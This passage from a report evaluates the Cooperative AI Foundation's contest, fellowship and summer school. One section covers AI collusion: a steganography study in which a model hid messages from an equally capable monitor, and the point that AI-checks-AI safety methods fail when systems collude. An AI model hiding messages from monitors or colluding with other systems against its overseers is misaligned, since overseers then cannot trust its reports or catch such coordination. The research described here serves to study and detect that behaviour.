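- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders;
- contestants on a reality show play a series of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

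Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2, a fairly small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote code around it, for example to give the agent a memory or make it do calculations. Because the teams did not choose the model, a rich team couldn't win by paying for a better one.

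The organisers tested how agents dealt with unfamiliar partners in two arrangements. In "resident" mode, copies of a team's agent made up most of the group, with a minority of outsiders. This could show whether a cooperative group stayed cooperative when somebody tried to exploit it. In "visitor" mode, the team's agent was in the minority and had to work out how everyone else behaved. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 hidden ones. The best agents then played each other to decide the winner.

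The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of their agents did better than the best baseline (a ready-made agent used for comparison). But Smith and colleagues later found that only five did significantly better than the baseline they used, the "rational agent", while most were about as good or significantly worse. The two results may use different baselines, and some of the 15 probably led by margins small enough to be luck.

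Agents averaged 0.426 out of a possible 1. Their results varied greatly, and in one scenario the average was close to 0.9. They had the most trouble when they needed to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. Each of these lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed from the rational baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion.

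These findings concern agents built in 2024 and are a poor guide to what agents can do in December 2026. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to give a meaningful answer. Several participants also reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios.

Better models don't necessarily cooperate more, though. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (September 2026) reports that recent models consistently chose the selfish option in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they reasoned at length first. That is also the textbook choice for a self-interested player in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, so the result may reflect the models' goals more than a lack of skill.

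The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) ran the *Concordia Contest 2024* mainly to build a community of researchers, and secondarily to produce better agents. It offered $10,000 in prizes, another $10,000 for travel, and up to $50,000 in computing credits for people from under-resourced and under-represented groups. Contestants eventually received $33,000 in computing support. The winner, Taehun Cha, was a PhD candidate at Korea University, and the runner-up had no institutional affiliation. CAIF also invited top performers to co-author the paper, which is valuable to someone with few publications. Smith and colleagues credit Manuela Chacon-Chamorro as a participant, and she attended the summer school in Marlow the year after the contest.

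Ranking the entrants in a contest meant to encourage cooperation can reward spite instead. Caspar Oesterheld, who worked on the risk report, explains this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. An agent that hurts its opponent without hurting itself gains nothing directly, but it may move up the ranking if the two are competing for a place.

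Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by hurting an opponent. But each agent then faces about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Oesterheld doesn't discuss Concordia, but the best agents in that contest played each other in the final round, so they too could have gained rank by hurting opponents.

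### One topic through the whole system: AI collusion

Collusion between AI agents has come up in the risk report, the fellowship, the summer school and the joint call. Hammond led the report's section on collusion. One of its case studies comes from a paper he co-wrote on steganography, the hiding of a secret message inside an innocent-looking one. The researchers asked one language model to send a hidden message to another while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 passed the message undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5.

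Hammond and colleagues wanted more research on how to prevent collusion between AI systems and how to detect it, including by looking inside models. They also wanted to know which AI safety methods would fail if the systems colluded. Several methods use one AI system to check another, which doesn't work if the two cooperate against the people in charge.

Aashiq Muhamed, one of the 2026 fellows, is working on much the same problem at Carnegie Mellon. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, he is building benchmarks that examine the internal mechanisms behind collusive reasoning as well as the agents' behaviour. This is useful because behaviour can be ambiguous. For example, two sellers that charge the same price may have colluded or may just have the same costs.

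Muhamed's project closely matches the research the report recommends, but the link is only a shared topic. Neither he nor CAIF has said that he got the idea from the report. He was already using similar methods to study how AI models coordinate, so he might well have chosen to study collusion anyway.

The report has a stronger connection with the summer school. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), Hammond told participants in Toronto that detecting and preventing AI collusion was a promising area for research. He had already written about the problem in the report and probably drew on that work, though CAIF does not say that he based the talk on it.

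The partners in the joint call name the 2025 risk report as one of three papers that inspired it, and they mention collusion first among the dangers the report describes. The reading for the call's research areas includes Hammond's steganography paper. The Cooperative AI Foundation also lists a paper on detecting collusion in games, which Hammond and colleagues had cited as progress towards a general method. The report therefore influenced what the partners invited people to study. Until they announce the awards, nobody outside the selection process can tell whether any of the money will fund work on collusion.

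## What is known about the programmes' impact

No independent evaluation of the summer school or the PhD fellowship appears to exist. The evidence comes almost entirely from CAIF and the people it works with. Most of it is about what participants felt or did, and very little is about what they would have done without the programmes.

### What CAIF has measured

The most specific figure concerns the 2024 summer school in Santa Cruz. In the announcement of CAIF's first Impact Report, Tilli wrote that 74% of attendees said the school had increased their motivation to pursue careers in cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) repeats the figure and adds that 46 people attended. Neither document reports the number of respondents, the wording of the question or any follow-up.

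How much the 74% figure shows depends on how many of the 46 attendees answered the survey. If all of them did, 34 reported feeling more motivated. If only 23 did, 17 reported this, and CAIF would know of an increase in just over a third of attendees. People who enjoyed the week were also probably more likely to respond.

Even a reliable figure for motivation would be weak evidence about careers, because someone can leave a week in California enthusiastic and still take the job they had already planned to take. But the figure could also understate the school's value. Most attendees had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, and a person who arrives fully committed can't report much of an increase. Asking the same people what they work on now, more than two years later, would be more useful.

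The 74% figure also comes from an introductory school, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) no longer runs. People at the advanced 2026 edition mostly needed better research ideas and contacts rather than more motivation. CAIF's recap of the Toronto school covers the talks, projects and prizes but gives no survey results.

CAIF openly acknowledges that its evidence is early. Because most results will take years, the trustees mainly assess "short-term execution success", meaning whether events run smoothly, lead to productive discussions and strengthen the field. This is reasonable for the fellowship, which chose its first members in late 2024, but less convincing for the summer school, whose first participants have had more than three years to change careers or publish.

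The trustees also wrote that the Impact Report would begin a yearly comparison of results with expectations. As of September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no second impact report.

### Why applications are a poor measure

CAIF wrote that the many good proposals among the 240 applications for its 2026 fellowships reflected "a rapidly growing interest in cooperative AI". That is probably true, especially since CAIF had by then restricted living stipends to a few top candidates. But people apply before a programme can affect them, and the number of applications also depends on publicity, the money on offer and how many people want to do AI safety research of any kind. MATS (2026), the mentoring programme where CAIF sponsored two scholars, had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, so its acceptance rate was about 5.5%, almost the same as CAIF's.

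According to the trustees' report, CAIF's staff judged 30% of the first round's applications to be relevant and of high quality. Based on the trustees' total of 150 applications, that is about 45 good applicants for 16 places.

The 29 or so good applicants whom CAIF turned down would make a natural comparison group. If they are now almost as likely as the fellows to work on cooperative AI, the fellowship probably changed little. The comparison would somewhat overstate the fellowship's effect, because CAIF presumably chose the strongest candidates, who were likely to do better anyway. But looking people up would take only a few days and would provide much better evidence than another count of applications.

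### What participants did next

Some participants have left a public record, and Claude Formanek's is the most encouraging. When CAIF chose him for its first cohort, he was a PhD candidate in Cape Town studying how agents can learn to cooperate from existing data rather than live practice. By 2026 he was helping to train others as a research manager on the Cape Town fellowship. In May, according to CAIF's seminar list, he gave a seminar on testing such methods in mixed-motive settings, and in August his poster on the subject won first prize in Toronto.

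CAIF especially values research on mixed-motive settings, so Formanek's work seems to have moved in the direction CAIF wanted. His short 2025 biography doesn't mention such settings. But he may already have planned this work when he applied, in which case the fellowship supported the change without causing it.

Nathaniel Sauerberg has been at least as visible. He gave a CAIF seminar on safe Pareto improvements in March 2026. In Toronto he was on the winning project team and was a runner-up for the poster prize, both for work on the same idea. But before CAIF chose him, he had already been, according to CAIF, a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, as well as a MATS scholar and a visitor at FOCAL, the Carnegie Mellon lab that CAIF helped to set up. So he would very likely have worked on cooperative AI without the fellowship.

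Zora Che is a better candidate for someone whom CAIF brought into the field. Her earlier research was on attacks on language models, watermarks for their output and algorithmic fairness. During her CAIF-sponsored MATS placement, she began studying how well models can judge their own knowledge. However, the placement ran in 2024–25 and CAIF announced her fellowship in January 2025. In July 2025, CAIF reported that she was still working on her MATS research and hoped to publish it. The two forms of support therefore overlapped, so she is not an example of one programme preparing someone for the next.

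Other fellows from the first cohort have also stayed active. Niklas Lauffer gave a CAIF seminar in June 2026, CAIF scheduled one by Chandler Smith and a colleague for November, and Emanuel Tewolde wrote a post for CAIF's blog about CoopEval, a framework for comparing ways of getting agents to cooperate. Smith and Marwa Abdulhai are listed first on the 2025 paper about the Concordia contest. But the contest took place before they became fellows, and Smith worked for CAIF, so little of the credit for that paper can go to the fellowship.

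These examples are limited as evidence because CAIF organised or published nearly all the activities that make the fellows visible. It naturally invites people it knows to give seminars, and a fellow who left the field would not appear on the list. The better test is whether fellows publish at major conferences, get research jobs and have their results used by people with no connection to CAIF. Most of the first cohort are probably still doing their PhDs, so it is too early to judge their careers.

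Participants' accounts suggest that the main benefit is the people they meet. Two days after the 2025 summer school ended, Chacon-Chamorro wrote that she had brought home new perspectives and collaborations, and that it was energising to meet so many people with similar interests. Her account is good evidence that the school can connect researchers. It is not evidence of whether the school recruits people to the field, because she was already a doctoral student with a paper on how groups of AI agents recover from disruption.

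### How much would have happened anyway

Judging by their biographies, at least ten of the first 16 fellows were already working on multi-agent AI or collective decision-making before the fellowship began. Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker belonged to FOCAL, and any credit CAIF deserves for their research may be due more to its $500,000 grant to the lab than to their fellowships.

The effect on the fellowship's value can be large. In the hypothetical example below, some of the 16 fellows would have done the same research without CAIF, and the rest would have worked on something unrelated. Only the total cost is real. It comes from the accounts, which show £278,142 for PhD fellowships in 2024, probably about one year's funding for the first cohort.

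| Fellows who would have done the same research anyway (hypothetical) | Researchers gained | Cost per researcher gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | £17,000 |
| 8 | 8 | £35,000 |
| 12 | 4 | £70,000 |
| 14 | 2 | £139,000 |

If 12 of the 16 fellows would have done the same work anyway, CAIF would have added only four researchers, at four times the apparent cost per researcher. Paying £70,000 for a year of an additional researcher's time might still be good value in a neglected field. But nobody can tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

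The example understates the programmes' impact in one respect, because a fellow who would have chosen the same topic anyway may do better research with more computing power and better contacts, or may stay in the field for longer. It also overstates the impact, because the researchers gained might otherwise have done something just as valuable. If Che had continued to study attacks on language models, cooperative AI would have had one fewer researcher, but AI safety as a whole might have had just as many.

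The accounts also show that only eight of the first 16 fellows received the full funding package. The other eight, whom CAIF called affiliates, received other benefits. CAIF therefore owed the first cohort at most about $320,000 a year for living costs, half the cost of 16 full stipends. The fellowship could influence the topic or quality of the affiliates' research, but probably not whether they could afford to do a PhD.

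CAIF's selection process only partly deals with this problem. Its test of neglectedness in the 2026 call, as copied in Granted AI's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellows Program (2026 Cohort)*, was how likely "very similar work" was to happen soon if the applicant's research did not go ahead. This tests whether the research is replaceable, but not whether the applicant needs the fellowship to do it. A student with a rare topic and a secure stipend would do very well, even if they would do the same research without the fellowship.

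CAIF could ask applicants what they would do if it turned them down, but they would have a reason to exaggerate their need. In its guidance on research grants, the foundation acknowledges that it is "often hard to evaluate" whether work would happen soon without its funding.

### Conflicts of interest

The field is so small that CAIF often has to judge people it already knows. Smith was a research engineer at CAIF when it made him a fellow. Tewolde and Berker are students of Vincent Conitzer, and two of the 2026 fellows are students of Jakob Foerster. CAIF lists both professors among its advisers.

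CAIF's published rule on conflicts of interest covers research grants. CAIF's advisers, affiliates and contractors can apply, and external reviewers play an important role in assessing their proposals. In its first two fellowship calls, CAIF promised to use outside reviewers "where required" but gave no separate rule for staff or for advisers' students. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* page lists CAIF's conflict of interest policies, including one for trustees, but doesn't reproduce them.

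The trustees reported no related-party transactions in 2024, but in accounting that term mainly covers trustees, senior managers and their families or businesses. It would not normally include a professor's student.

None of this shows favouritism, since Conitzer and Foerster are leading researchers in the field and their students are likely to write strong proposals. But those students also have expert supervisors and a lab that works on the subject, so they are among the applicants most likely to do the research without CAIF.

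### Endorsements from outside

The closest thing to an outside check is the audit of CAIF's 2024 accounts. The auditors concluded that the accounts gave a true and fair view of its finances. They also read the trustees' description of the year's work, which includes the 74% figure. They found nothing to report but gave no assurance about the description.

CAIF spent £1.73 million in 2024, about 16% of it on the PhD fellowships. It spent another £249,931 on events, but its accounts give no separate figure for the summer school. If the school and that year's retreat for 38 senior researchers account for all the events spending, the average cost was about £3,000 per participant. At that cost, the week-long school is good value only if it starts careers in the field rather than confirming plans participants already had.

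Several funders have shown confidence in CAIF, though their support does not measure its results. Macroscopic Ventures committed $11.4 million over four years, including $3 million for 2024. It presumably thinks the work is worthwhile, but it also helped to found CAIF, and one of its grantmaking officers joined the board in 2025. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA are more independent, and they showed that they take multi-agent safety seriously and trust CAIF as a partner by joining the 2026 funding call. However, the call pays for research projects, and the partners published no assessment of the summer school or the fellowship with it.

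The Cape Town fellowship also received money from other AI safety funders. Some of that support came before the programme started, so it reflected expectations rather than results, as did most comments on the organisers' Manifund appeal. One supporter wrote that cooperative AI was severely underfunded. Another praised the team but declared a conflict of interest because he was a strategic director on the project.

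That fellowship now has its own impact report, presumably written by the organisers. Leo Hyams, whose organisation AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, shared a short version on Manifund and called the fellowship "a great success". He also told the Cooperative AI Foundation that it had produced "phenomenal outcomes". Hyams was responsible for the programme, so his views are not an independent assessment.

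Some of the results are easier to check. The fellows' research posters are public, and more than 80 guests came to the closing event. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low, who built the debate tool Habermolt in Cape Town, received an honourable mention in Toronto four months later for a poster on AI representatives. They were still presenting research in the field after the programme ended, but four months is too short to show a lasting career change.

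### How MATS follows its alumni

MATS has done more than CAIF to track what participants do afterwards. In the third quarter of 2025, it surveyed its alumni about their employer, publications and funding since the programme, and how MATS had helped them. It received 123 responses.

About 64% of the 106 respondents in the breakdown by cohort had published something since taking part. The share was about 77% in the older cohorts and 36% in the two most recent ones. This supports CAIF's argument that research training takes time to produce results. It also suggests that CAIF could learn something useful within a few years, without waiting for the field to mature.

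Alumni most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 mentions), but a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21) together received more than twice as many mentions. These benefits help the person who gets them but may be worth less to the field, which gains nothing if a better CV helps a fellow win a job that an equally good researcher would otherwise have taken.

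MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond to its survey, and that their opinions about what the programme did for them are not controlled estimates. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. CAIF would face the same problems with a survey, but its first two cohorts had only 30 PhD fellows, so it could contact all of them and look up the public work of anyone who didn't reply.
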